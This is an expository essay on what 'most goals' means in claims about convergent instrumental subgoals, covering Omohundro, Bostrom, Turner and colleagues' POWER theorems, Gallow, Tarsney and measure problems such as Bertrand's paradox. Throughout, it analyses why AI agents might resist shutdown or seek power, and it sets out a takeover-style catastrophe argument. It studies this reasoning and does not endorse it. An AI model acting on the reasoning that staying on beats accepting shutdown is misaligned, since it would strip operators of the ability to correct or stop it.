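# What "most goals" means in claims about convergent instrumental subgoals

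## The claim about most goals and the terms it uses

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate objectives, such as staying in operation, keeping their present aims and acquiring resources. Writers on artificial intelligence use it to predict how an advanced system might behave when nobody knows its ultimate aims, and several well-known arguments that such systems could be dangerous depend on it. The claim is almost always made about "most" goals, "almost all" goals or "a wide range" of goals. Nobody can survey the population of all goals, so it is unclear at first what "most" of them could mean.

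### Final goals and instrumental subgoals

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental subgoal is something the agent pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of drivers, who have many destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel sometimes. Here, reaching the destination is the final goal and getting fuel is the instrumental subgoal. A petrol company can predict the stops without knowing where anyone is going. A subgoal is convergent if it is useful for most final goals, in some stated sense of "most".

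Even in the example of drivers, whether "most destinations" require refuelling depends on whether one counts addresses or the trips people make. Most addresses in a large country are too far away to reach on one tank of fuel, but most trips are short enough to make without refuelling.

### How Omohundro and Bostrom put the claim

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that certain "drives" would appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. His recurring example is a robot built to play chess. In the version in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games if someone unplugs it, so it acquires the subgoal of preventing anyone from doing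 so. It also acquires the subgoals of getting more computing power, which would improve its play, and money, which would buy chess books and tutors.

Omohundro reached his general claim by noting that nothing in this reasoning depends on chess. "Most goals require physical and computational resources," he wrote in 2013, and in a conference talk (transcribed in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*) he said that having more resources helps "for almost all goals". The chess argument applies to any goal that the agent can serve better by acting later or with more means, but it doesn't show what share of all goals are like that. Some are not. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, so stopping to hoard resources would only delay it.

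The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the claim its name and usual wording. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, attaining certain things would make an agent's goal more likely to be realized "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". From this he inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) divides this inference into a claim about goal realization and a claim about goal pursuit. Bostrom discussed five candidates: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

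Bostrom did not specify a measure, which is a rule that assigns sizes to sets of goals. Without one, "a wide range" of goals could still be a small minority of all goals. Prime numbers, for example, occur over an unlimited range, but the share of whole numbers up to N that are prime approaches zero as N grows. Just before the official statement, Bostrom made a stronger claim about objectives useful for "almost any final goal", and readers have tended to remember that version.

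The official wording also covers a range of situations, and Bostrom attached several caveats to that part. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent without technology that makes resources easy to gather may find that gathering them isn't worth the effort, and one that arrives after its rivals have taken everything may have nothing left to gather. Bostrom compares this to filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent subgoal for people today because it averts trouble that would get in the way of most other things they want, but only in societies that levy such taxes. Gallow treats goals and situations differently. He writes that he knows a natural way to spread probabilities over an agent's desires but not over the decisions it might face, so he usually fixes the decision and varies the desires.

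Alongside convergence, Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis, which is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. He noted that this does not imply that giving a superintelligent system an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. The thesis is about which agents are possible, so it allows a very large range of goals without assigning a likelihood to any part of that range.

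### Utility, reward and probability

Formal work on convergence represents a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The gaps between the numbers represent how the agent trades off outcomes under risk. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to that outcome. For example, if an agent assigns utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 to three outcomes, an even gamble between the best and the worst has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent would rather have the middle outcome for certain.

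Theorists usually assume that an agent always picks an action with the highest expected utility. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) calls this a substantive assumption about instrumental rationality, but says it leaves the agent's final goals entirely open.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns behaviour that earns numerical rewards. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the environment, or to each state together with an action. The agent tries to maximise the sum or average of these numbers over time, often giving later rewards less weight. Unlike a utility function over outcomes, which scores only how things end, a reward function can score every step.

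A probability distribution assigns probabilities to a range of possibilities, such as possible goals, so that the probabilities add up to one. A distribution over utility functions gives the probability that an agent's utility function belongs to any given set of such functions. Someone who knew the agent's goal exactly would put all the probability on a single function.

### An agent that may stay on

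A small example makes it easy to do calculations about the claim about most goals. Suppose operators are about to shut an agent down. If the agent lets them, there is one possible outcome. If it stays on, it can later choose its favorite of *k* other outcomes, without giving anything up or taking any risk. The agent's final goal is its assignment of utilities to these *k* + 1 outcomes.

Now suppose a random process sets the utilities, drawing each one separately from the same distribution. Suppose too that the distribution is continuous, which makes the chance of a tie zero. Exactly one outcome then comes out on top. Since the process treats all the outcomes alike, each has the same chance of being that one, and shutdown is best with probability

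$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

The chance that shutting down is best is 50% with one alternative ending, 10% with nine, and 1% with 99. In the remaining cases the agent does better by staying on, because that gives it access to more of the endings that could rank highest. The agent need not value its own survival for this to hold. The shape of the distribution makes no difference, so a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 gives the same answer as a bell curve.

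Alexander Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used the same reasoning in their formal theory of power-seeking, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They considered an agent that cares only about its next reward, and observed that if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, two neighbouring states are equally likely to have the larger reward.

### Four readings of "most"

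With nine endings available, someone might report the result as "most goals favour staying on". That sentence can mean at least four things.

"Most" can refer to a count of goals. If each strict ranking of the ten outcomes is one goal, there are 10!, or 3,628,800, goals, and shutdown comes first in 9!, or 362,880, of them. Goals that favour staying on therefore outnumber those that favour shutdown by nine to one. This method works because the list is finite, and it stops working once goals can differ by degrees. Gallow proved that in any one-off decision, if two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each act. Counting alone cannot rank two such infinite collections. Turner and colleagues counted within one finite family at a time, consisting of all the ways of reshuffling one reward function's values among the states. They acknowledged in a footnote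 that this weights every member equally, although people may in practice be more likely to specify some members than others.

"Most" can also refer to volume. If utilities run from 0 to 1, each utility function over three outcomes is a point inside an ordinary cube, with one coordinate per outcome. The functions that rank shutdown first fill a pyramid whose base is one face of the cube and whose tip is the opposite corner at zero. Its volume is one third of the cube's, which matches the formula for *k* = 2. With more outcomes the cube has more dimensions. If shutdown has utility *x*, each of the *k* other utilities lies below *x* across a fraction *x* of its range, so the favourable region has volume

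$$\int_0^1 x^k\,dx = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

or one tenth when *k* is 9. Tarsney uses this cube but does not assume that probability follows volume. He requires only that every region with some volume gets some probability, that swapping utilities between outcomes changes no probabilities, and that the agent almost certainly has some preference among the outcomes.

The probabilities may instead describe an observer's credences, or degrees of belief. Somebody who knows nothing about the agent's goal has no reason to treat shutdown differently from the nine endings, so they may reasonably have a credence of 90% that staying on serves the agent better. Both Gallow and Tarsney understand random goals this way. Gallow tells readers to think of the distribution as their own uncertainty about the agent's desires, and Tarsney derives his conditions from what ignorance of an agent's goal seems to justify.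 Credences should change with evidence, so an observer who learned that the developers had spent months training the agent to accept shutdown should no longer have a credence of 90%.

The remaining reading is a frequency, the share of the AI systems people will actually build whose goals favour staying on. If developers successfully trained 900 of a thousand deployed agents in the position described to rank shutdown first, staying on would be best for at most 100 of them, even though it would still be best in nine tenths of the cube. The frequency could also be higher than nine tenths. If developers rewarded long stretches of uninterrupted work, nearly all of the thousand agents might do better by staying on.

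These readings agree in the small example because the random draws were set up to treat every outcome alike. In other cases, a credence based on ignorance can easily differ from the actual frequency. For example, someone who doesn't know a coin's bias may have a credence of one half in heads, even if the coin lands heads 95 times in a hundred.

### Why the quantifier matters to arguments about catastrophe

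Thorstad sets out a leading version of the argument for catastrophic risk, due to the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The argument is that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents at reasonable cost and will have strong incentives to do so. Building agents whose goals match human intentions will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Convergence supports both the premise about power-seeking, because power helps with many goals, and the premise about difficulty, because useful goals that power doesn't help with are hard to find.

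Both premises concern systems that people build and deploy, so the argument needs a frequency among those systems. The theorems mostly give counts, volumes and the credences of an ignorant observer. Deriving a frequency from these requires arguing either that training selects goals more or less at random or that what is known about training should barely change the ignorant observer's credence. Tarsney reconstructs the argument in terms of the observer's credence, reasoning that if most possible goals give agents a default tendency to seek power, and alignment is hard, then developers should not be extremely confident before deployment that they have trained the tendency out. Tarsney himself thinks it is unclear whether alignment will be that hard. Gallow grants random sampling for the sake of argument, but notes that an agent trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that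 task than to want any of the countless other things it might. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that avoiding the bad ones may still be difficult.

The frequency the argument needs depends on its conclusion. Gallow's target is Bostrom's later claim that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine, which seems to require a frequency near a majority. Carlsmith's premise is only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power. If one in a hundred deployed agents would resist shutdown, a thousand would include about ten that did, which might be enough for Carlsmith's argument if those ten were capable enough. A proof that 99% of the cube favours staying on would not by itself establish that any deployed agent will resist shutdown.

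## Why a set of possible goals does not come with a measure

A figure such as 99% of the cube depends on choosing to measure sets of goals by volume, and most statements of the convergence thesis don't specify a measure. Thorstad quotes three recent examples from the philosophical literature, in which certain subgoals are useful for "a wide variety of final goals", "a wide range" of them, or "almost any final goal", with no measure given.

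Counting can't replace a measure when there are infinitely many goals, because the share of them with a given property can depend on the order in which they are listed. In the usual order, half of the whole numbers are even. If two odd numbers are listed before each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on), every whole number still appears eventually, but only about a third of any long initial stretch is even. Goals that vary continuously can't be put in a list at all. Pairing off their members doesn't supply a measure either. The philosopher Shackel points out in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that every point on a short line can be paired with exactly one point on a longer line, with none left over.

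### The principle of indifference and Bertrand's paradox

Treating all goals as equally likely can work for a finite list of goals, but not for an endless one. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the name "principle of indifference" to the rule that alternatives have equal probability if nobody knows a reason to expect one of them over the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a prize behind one of three doors, where the chance of picking the right door is one third. If the list of alternatives is endless, equal probabilities cannot add up to one, because their total is zero if each is zero and infinite if each is positive.

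One can spread probability evenly over the range of a continuous quantity, but the result depends on which quantity one picks. The encyclopedia's example is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If the side lengths are evenly spread, half of the cubes have sides shorter than six inches. A six-inch cube has faces of a quarter of a square foot, so if the face areas are evenly spread from zero to one square foot, only a quarter of the cubes have sides that short. If the volumes are evenly spread, an eighth do.

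Joseph Bertrand published the original version of this paradox in the 1880s. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the same circle. The answer is a third, a half or a quarter, depending on whether one spreads the chords evenly by their angle at a fixed point on the circle, by their distance from the centre or by the position of their midpoints.

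The same thing happens with goals. Suppose an agent ranks shutdown between a best ending, with utility 1, and a worst ending, with utility 0. Resisting gives it an even chance of each, so it resists if its utility for shutdown, *u*, is below 0.5. If *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of all such agents resist. The same agents can also be described by how they compare shutdown with a plan that has two independent steps, each of which succeeds with probability *q*. The plan leads to the best ending if both steps succeed and to the worst otherwise, so the agent is indifferent between the plan and shutdown when *q*² = *u*. Every agent has exactly one such *q*, so *q* describes its goal as completely as *u* does. But *u* is below 0.5 whenever *q* is below about 0.71, so if *q* is spread evenly instead, about 71% of the agents resist.

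Shackel describes two attempts to rescue the principle. The philosopher Louis Marinoff held that Bertrand had combined several questions, one for each physical procedure that might produce a chord, and that each has its own answer. Bas van Fraassen had already objected that the principle was supposed to work without information about the procedure. If we already know which quantity is evenly spread, we don't need the principle. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued instead that equivalent problems must have the same answer. Bertrand's question doesn't mention where the circle is, so moving the circle slightly should make no difference, and Jaynes showed that only one distribution meets this requirement. Shackel replies that Jaynes has solved a narrower problem than the one Bertrand posed.

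Both strategies can be applied to goals. Naming a procedure would mean saying how the agents got their goals, which turns the claim into one about a frequency. Following Jaynes would mean finding changes to the problem that shouldn't affect the answer, and the natural candidate is swapping the utilities of different outcomes. Tarsney requires that such swaps leave all probabilities unchanged. That requirement doesn't decide between 50% and 71%, however. Choosing at random which of the three outcomes is best, middle and worst treats the outcomes alike, whether one then spreads the middle utility evenly over *u* or over *q*.

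### How finely to divide the outcomes

Swapping utilities between outcomes requires a list of outcomes, and there is more than one way to draw up the list. In the example with nine other endings, shutdown was one of ten outcomes and ranked first with a probability of 10%. But the operators might switch the agent off at any of nine different times. If each time counts as a separate outcome, the list contains nine shutdowns and the nine endings available to an agent that stays on. If each of these 18 outcomes gets its own independent draw, some version of shutdown ranks first with probability 9/18, or 50%, even though only the description of the agent's situation has changed. Splitting each of the other nine endings into a hundred versions, while leaving shutdown whole, would reduce shutdown's probability of ranking first to 1 in 901.

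The 50% figure also assumes that an agent that accepts shutdown can choose the time. If it can't, and all nine times are equally likely, it compares the average of nine utilities with the best of nine others. If the utilities are drawn uniformly, the average is higher only about 0.6% of the time.

The probability theorist Terrence Fine, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described the general problem. Someone who is truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is also ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, but the principle of indifference gives different probabilities depending on which of these it is applied to. In physics, it is sometimes possible to check which division is right. If two particles can each be in either of two states, there are four arrangements if it matters which particle is which, and three if it doesn't. If the arrangements are equally likely,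 the probability that the particles share a state is 1/2 with four arrangements and 2/3 with three. Photons follow the second pattern, while electrons never share a state. Physicists could not have worked this out in advance by reasoning about indifference.

Giving all nine shutdowns the same utility, instead of drawing a separate one for each, returns the probability that shutdown ranks first to 10%. This correction is sensible, since an agent that wants to prove theorems would hardly care whether the operators switch it off at nine o'clock or at ten. But it relies on a judgement about which outcomes are similar. It also gives up symmetry over the longer list, because the distribution now treats two shutdowns differently from a shutdown and some other ending. Tarsney starts from a finite set of outcomes and imposes symmetry on it, but his conditions don't determine how finely to divide the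 world into outcomes.

### The scale of a utility function

Two utility functions represent the same preferences, including preferences about risk, if one is a positive linear transformation of the other:

$$v(o)=a\,u(o)+b,\qquad a>0.$$

Multiplying utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 by 20 and adding 10 gives 30, 22 and 10. Both scales represent the same preferences. For example, on each one the agent prefers the middle outcome to an even gamble between the other two. If the numbers are unrestricted, every set of preferences appears infinitely many times and the whole space has infinite volume, so a share of it has no meaning. Theorists therefore need a normalisation, a rule that fixes the scale.

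Tarsney confines utilities to the range from 0 to 1, and notes that with finitely many outcomes this excludes no preferences. Different rules can still give those preferences different weights. Suppose there are three outcomes, and the agent can either have the middle one for certain or take a gamble with a one-in-four chance of the best and otherwise the worst. One rule treats the three utilities as coordinates of a point in a cube and gives equal volumes equal probability, so 25% of utility functions favour the gamble. Another rule subtracts the average from each utility and rescales so that the squares add up to one. The normalised functions then form a circle, and if equal arcs get equal probability, about 23% favour the gamble.

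The difference is small here, and it disappears for the choice between shutdown and nine other endings, because rescaling never changes which outcome ranks first. Scale matters much more when we average over goals, because multiplying one goal's utilities by a thousand doesn't change its preferences but allows that goal to dominate the average.

### Infinitely many outcomes

If outcomes can differ continuously, for instance in the exact moment at which something happens, there are infinitely many of them. A utility function then has infinitely many coordinates, and the cube has infinitely many dimensions. Ordinary volume does not extend to such spaces. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke, in *Prevalence*, state the obstacle for infinite-dimensional separable Banach spaces. These are spaces of vectors with well-behaved lengths and no gaps, in which some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to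 every point. The space of continuous functions on an interval is an example. Volume is translation-invariant, meaning that shifting a set doesn't change its size. In these spaces, any translation-invariant measure that isn't zero everywhere gives infinite size to every open set, however small. (An open set is one that contains a small ball around each of its points.)

To prove this, suppose some ball has finite size. In infinitely many dimensions, it contains infinitely many separate balls with a quarter of its radius. These all have the same size, because each is a shifted copy of the others. Their sizes must add up to something finite, so each must be zero. But countably many balls of this smaller radius cover the whole space, so the whole space also has size zero.

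Probability distributions still exist on these spaces, but none of them is uniform in the way volume is. With a countably infinite list of outcomes, one can still draw each utility independently between 0 and 1. But the functions lying within 0.1 of any given function at every outcome then have probability zero, since infinitely many draws would all have to land close to their targets. For continuous functions, Hunt and colleagues mention Wiener measure, the distribution of a randomly wandering path. It is useful for some problems, but shifting a set of probability zero can give it positive probability.

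Their own solution generalises only the idea of a negligible set. They call a set "shy" if some probability distribution, confined to a compact region, gives probability zero to the set and to all its shifted copies. A property holds for "almost every" function if the exceptions form a shy set. For example, almost every continuous function is too jagged to have a slope anywhere. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) also uses shy sets, because the idea of a negligible set carries over to infinite dimensions but volume doesn't. However, this kind of definition cannot express a share such as 90%. Topology offers another version of "almost every", called genericity, but Hunt and colleagues list cases in which it conflicts with probability. Even on the ordinary number line, a generic set can have length zero.

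The shutdown example also works differently with infinitely many outcomes. Suppose there is one shutdown outcome and infinitely many other endings, with utilities drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With probability one, some other ending is better than shutdown. But no ending is best, because the utilities come arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it, so an agent that always picks the best outcome has no outcome to pick. If shutdown also comes in infinitely many versions, both options contain outcomes with utilities arbitrarily close to 1, and neither can be said to contain the better ones. Taking a limit of finite cases does not resolve this. With *m* shutdowns and *k* other endings, the probability that the best outcome is a shutdown is *m*/(*m* + *k*), which can approach any value from 0 to 1 depending on how quickly each list grows.

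### Independent draws and symmetric distributions

For a finite list of outcomes, drawing each utility independently from a uniform distribution lets us calculate the probability that a goal has any given property. But this relies on the strong assumptions that the utility of one outcome gives no information about the utility of a similar one, and that utilities near 0.9 are exactly as likely as utilities near 0.5.

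A theorist who can't defend those assumptions can require only symmetry between outcomes. The utilities can then depend on one another and follow any pattern. Provided that ties have probability zero, each of ten outcomes still comes first with a probability of 10%. Turner and colleagues' counts of reshuffled reward functions use the same symmetry. Symmetry determines less when the choice involves risk, as it does for the agent that ranks shutdown between the best and worst endings and has an even chance of each if it resists. If most such agents care about little except reaching the best ending, *u* is usually close to 0 and nearly all of them resist. If most care about little except avoiding the worst, *u* is usually close to 1 and hardly any do. Both distributions can be symmetric, so symmetry alone allows almost any proportion of agents to resist.

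### Weighting goals by simplicity

Neither approach depends on what the outcomes are. Most of the functions in a high-dimensional cube are patternless lists of numbers, unlike goals such as "make paperclips" or "cure cancer". The article on instrumental convergence at Arbital, a wiki with many pages on AI alignment, restricts the claim to goals with a compact description and, unusually, proposes a procedure for counting them.

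The article treats a utility function as a computer program that reads a description of an outcome and returns a number. One chooses a simple programming language, such as that of Turing machines or Python with most of its libraries removed, and a way of writing its programs as strings of zeros and ones. One then takes all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long and discards those that aren't bounded and tractable. A program has to finish in a realistic time, and its utilities have to be regular enough that a realistic amount of computing power can find plans that score well. A strategy counts as convergent if, given what we believe about the universe, it appears that the best findable plans for at least 90% of the remaining utility functions would include it. The article calls the 90% threshold arbitrary.

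A finite set of programs avoids the problem of infinite counting. The proposal also handles the nine shutdowns fairly well. A short program can't hold a separate number for every describable outcome, so it usually gives the same score to outcomes that differ only in details it doesn't check. A program that counts paperclips ignores the time of the shutdown unless the time affects the number of paperclips. How well the proposal handles such cases depends partly on the language used to describe the outcomes, which the article also leaves open.

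Nobody could carry out the count. There are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ strings of the permitted lengths, and the 90% is explicitly a judgement made "in an intuitive sense". It is also unclear how much the procedure favours simplicity. There are twice as many strings of 1,000 bits as of 999, so just over half of all the candidates have the maximum length, and those of 900 bits or fewer make up about one in 10³⁰. If each distinct function counts once, simple goals may be a negligible minority. If each program counts once, the outcome depends on the language. For example, if the computer ignores anything after the end of a program, 2⁹⁵⁰ of the 1,000-bit strings begin with a given 50-bit program and 2⁹⁴⁰ with a given 60-bit one, so the shorter program gets about a thousand times the weight. This is close to the usual form of simplicity weighting, in which each extra bit of description halves a goal's probability.

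Description length itself depends on the programming language. A standard result, the invariance theorem, limits how much. For any two languages A and B that can express every computation, there is a constant *c* such that

$$|K_A(x)-K_B(x)|\le c\quad\text{for every }x,$$

where *K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program for *x*. The reason is that one can write an interpreter for B in A. Any program in B then becomes a program in A at the fixed extra cost of the interpreter, and the same works in reverse.

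The constant doesn't depend on *x*, so it matters little for objects whose descriptions are much longer than the interpreter. Goals of up to 1,000 bits may not be long enough. A difference of *c* bits changes a goal's weight by a factor of up to 2ᶜ. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, the theorem allows a change by a factor of about 10³⁰¹, which is larger than the ratio between the weights of the shortest and longest programs in the count.

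The majority can reverse even when the constant is tiny. Suppose that 90% of the programs in some language favour staying on. Now define a second language in which any program that begins with 0 means "prefer to be switched off", whatever follows, and any program that begins with 1 runs the rest as a program in the first language. Every other goal needs at most one extra bit. But half of all strings favour shutdown, and all of them pass the filter, so the share of programs that favour staying on falls to roughly 45% or less.

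The second language is obviously rigged, and the requirement that the language be simple is meant to exclude such cases. But measuring a language's simplicity requires describing it in another language. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap ran into a similar problem when he tried to derive probabilities from the structure of a formal language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many regard a canonical language for this purpose as "a pipe dream". A simplicity measure is probably still closer than the volume of a cube to what people have in mind when they talk about possible goals. Whether neural networks tend to learn simple goals is a separate, empirical question.

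### Whether a randomly selected goal means anything

Some critics conclude that the phrase "a randomly selected goal" has no usable meaning. They argue that if a theorist can get any share by choosing a suitable distribution, a theorem about one distribution reflects that choice more than it reflects facts about goals. They hold that the only measure that isn't arbitrary is the one that actual training induces, which nobody can calculate by reasoning alone.

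In an online discussion of a draft of his paper, Gallow responded to objections to his probability distribution over desires. He said he had chosen the most natural one he could find, in an attempt to be charitable to the convergence thesis, and asked which distribution the thesis's defenders had in mind if his was wrong. This is a fair question for people who assert that most goals favour power, but it doesn't answer critics who think that there is no right distribution and that the assertion should be dropped.

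A better reply is that a conclusion doesn't need any particular measure if it holds under every reasonable one. Under Tarsney's definitions, a tendency counts as convergent only if the comparison between the two choices comes out the same way for every distribution that meets his conditions. This reply also fits the view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to critics of indifference, that a completely ignorant person should have imprecise probabilities. Such a person would consider a set of distributions and assert only what is true under all of them.

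The reply depends on which measures count as reasonable. If shutdown is one outcome among ten, it ranks first 10% of the time under every symmetric distribution without ties. If shutdown is instead split into nine outcomes, for a total of 18, some version of it ranks first 50% of the time under every such distribution. Both results are robust in Tarsney's sense, but they conflict. To rely on either, one needs a reason to think that its list divides up the outcomes correctly.

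Some conclusions hold however one lists or weights the outcomes. If an agent that stays on can switch itself off later, with exactly the same result as accepting shutdown at once, then staying on is at least as good for every possible utility function. A measure is necessary only to say how often it is strictly better. Tarsney thinks survival may often be close to this case, because an idealised agent could survive and then do nothing. He also accepts that most real choices, if not all, close off some possibilities that the alternatives would have left open. An agent that resists its operators and later shuts itself down brings about a different outcome from one that cooperates, and goals that depend on the difference can favour accepting shutdown.

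## Counting reward functions by permutation

A claim about most goals can avoid needing a measure over every possible goal by comparing each goal only with rearranged versions of itself. Turner and colleagues used this method in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (conference version, 2021). Their theorems compare how many rearrangements of a reward function's values favour each choice. In environments with a certain kind of symmetry, the choice that keeps more options open is favoured by at least as many rearrangements as the alternative.

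### States, policies and optimal actions

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent's environment in reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, based only on the current state and the agent's action. Turner and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions. They leave the reward function unspecified so that they can vary the goal while holding the environment fixed.

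The discount rate, γ, determines the weight of later rewards. A reward *t* steps from now has γᵗ times the weight of an immediate one. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. An agent that follows policy π from state *s* has the discounted visit distribution

$$\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E\left[\mathbf e_{s_t}\right],$$

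where *s*ₜ is the state at time *t*, and **e** is a list with a 1 for that state and a 0 for every other state. The result is a list of the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits counting for less. If the agent stays in one state forever, that state has the entry 1/(1 − γ) and all the others have 0. If it alternates between two states, the one it starts in has 1/(1 − γ²) and the other has γ/(1 − γ²).

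A policy's value is the sum of the entries in its visit distribution, each multiplied by the reward for that state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. Each visit distribution represents one of the agent's options. Some options are never uniquely best, whatever the rewards. For example, an agent that can stay in either of two states never does strictly better by alternating between them. Such options are called dominated in the theory and can be ignored.

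Given a distribution 𝒟 over reward functions, the probability that action *a* is optimal in state *s* is

$$\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(s,a,\gamma)=\mathbb P_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left(\text{some optimal policy for }R\text{ takes }a\text{ in }s\right).$$

If two actions tie, both are optimal, so the probabilities for different actions can add up to more than one.

### POWER in an environment with two rooms

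The paper's main example has a start state with three exits. One leads to shutdown, a state the agent can never leave. The other two each lead through an entrance into a room, one on the left and one on the right, and the agent can't leave either room. Each room has a lower and an upper position. In the right room, the agent can stay in either position or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in the lower position, but if it moves to the upper one, it has to return on the next step.

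Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which they take from one prominent philosophical account. Their formal version, written in capitals, is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

*V*\* is the value of an optimal policy from state *s*, so the formula averages how well the agent could do across the goals in 𝒟. It subtracts the reward for *s* because the agent cannot control where it already is. The fraction at the front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

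Suppose the reward for each state is an independent draw from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent receives the same reward at every step, and the average of one draw is 1/2. From the lower position on the right, the agent can spend all its time in whichever position has the higher reward. The larger of two uniform draws is 2/3 on average, so the POWER of this state is 2/3.

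The lower position on the left is a little more complicated. If its reward is the higher of the two, the agent stays there. If the upper position has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only on every other step. Either way, its discounted average is

$$\frac{\max(r_{\text{lower}},r_{\text{upper}})+\gamma\,r_{\text{lower}}}{1+\gamma},$$

and averaging over the draws gives a POWER of

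$$\frac{\tfrac23+\tfrac12\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

When γ is close to 0, the left room's POWER is close to 2/3, because only the next step matters and the agent can spend it in either position. As γ approaches 1, the left room's POWER falls toward 7/12, or about 0.58. The left room therefore has more POWER than shutdown and less than the right room whenever γ is strictly between 0 and 1.

The paper also proves that two states have similar POWER if the agent can move from each to the other in one step. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 at a discount rate of γ = 0.99. For a patient agent, large differences in POWER therefore come mainly from moves that are hard to reverse, such as entering shutdown.

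The definition assumes that the agent can find an optimal policy for any goal. By this standard, everyone who can choose a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning ticket. An appendix defines a version of POWER that depends on which policies the agent can find. In its example, an agent could reach any of five final states, but reaching two of them requires finding two particular actions among an enormous number. With uniform rewards and γ equal to 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once it can reach the three easy states, and to 5/6 once it can reach all five.

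POWER also depends on the distribution. If 𝒟 puts all its probability on a reward function that is 1 in shutdown and 0 everywhere else, shutdown has the highest possible POWER. The comparison between 1/2 and 2/3 therefore holds for uniform independent draws, and a different distribution can reverse it.

### Orbits and the definition of "most"

To avoid relying on one distribution over reward functions, Turner and colleagues start with any distribution 𝒟 and permute the states. A permutation φ changes which state gets which reward. Applying φ to every reward function in 𝒟 produces a new distribution, φ·𝒟. The orbit of 𝒟 is the set of all distributions that such permutations produce.

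If 𝒟 puts all its probability on a single reward function, its orbit represents all the permutations of that function. For instance, a function that gives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in every other has one distinct permutation per state. The theorems therefore apply to a known goal as well as to an unknown one. If 𝒟 instead draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution, permuting the states doesn't change 𝒟, so its orbit has only one member.

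The paper then defines what it means for one quantity, *f*₁, to be at least as great as another, *f*₂, for most distributions in a class. For every distribution 𝒟 in the class, the following must be true:

$$\left|\{\mathcal D'\in\text{orbit}(\mathcal D):f_1(\mathcal D')>f_2(\mathcal D')\}\right|\;\ge\;\left|\{\mathcal D'\in\text{orbit}(\mathcal D):f_1(\mathcal D')<f_2(\mathcal D')\}\right|.$$

The vertical bars give the number of members in a set. The two quantities being compared could be the POWER of two states or the probabilities that two actions are optimal. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which each member of the orbit supports whichever quantity it makes larger and abstains if they are equal. The left-hand side must not lose the vote in any orbit.

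### One orbit worked by hand

A small version of the shutdown example has four states: start, off, A and B. At the start, the agent can accept shutdown and enter the off state for good, or stay on and enter A. From A, it can remain or move to B, and from B, it can remain or go back to A. Assigning the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four states in every possible order gives an orbit of 24 reward functions.

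The start state's reward doesn't affect the choice, because the agent receives it either way. Suppose it is 0 and γ is 0.9. This leaves six ways to assign the other rewards. If the agent accepts shutdown, it receives the off state's reward at every later step. If it stays on and remains in A, it receives A's reward at every later step. If it moves from A to B and remains there, its discounted average reward is one tenth of A's reward plus nine tenths of B's.

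| Off | A | B | Accept shutdown | Stay on | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Accept |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.9 | Accept |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.9 | Stay on |

Staying on is better for four of the six reward functions. The count is the same if the start state's reward is 1, 2 or 3, so staying on is better for 16 of the 24 reward functions in the orbit.

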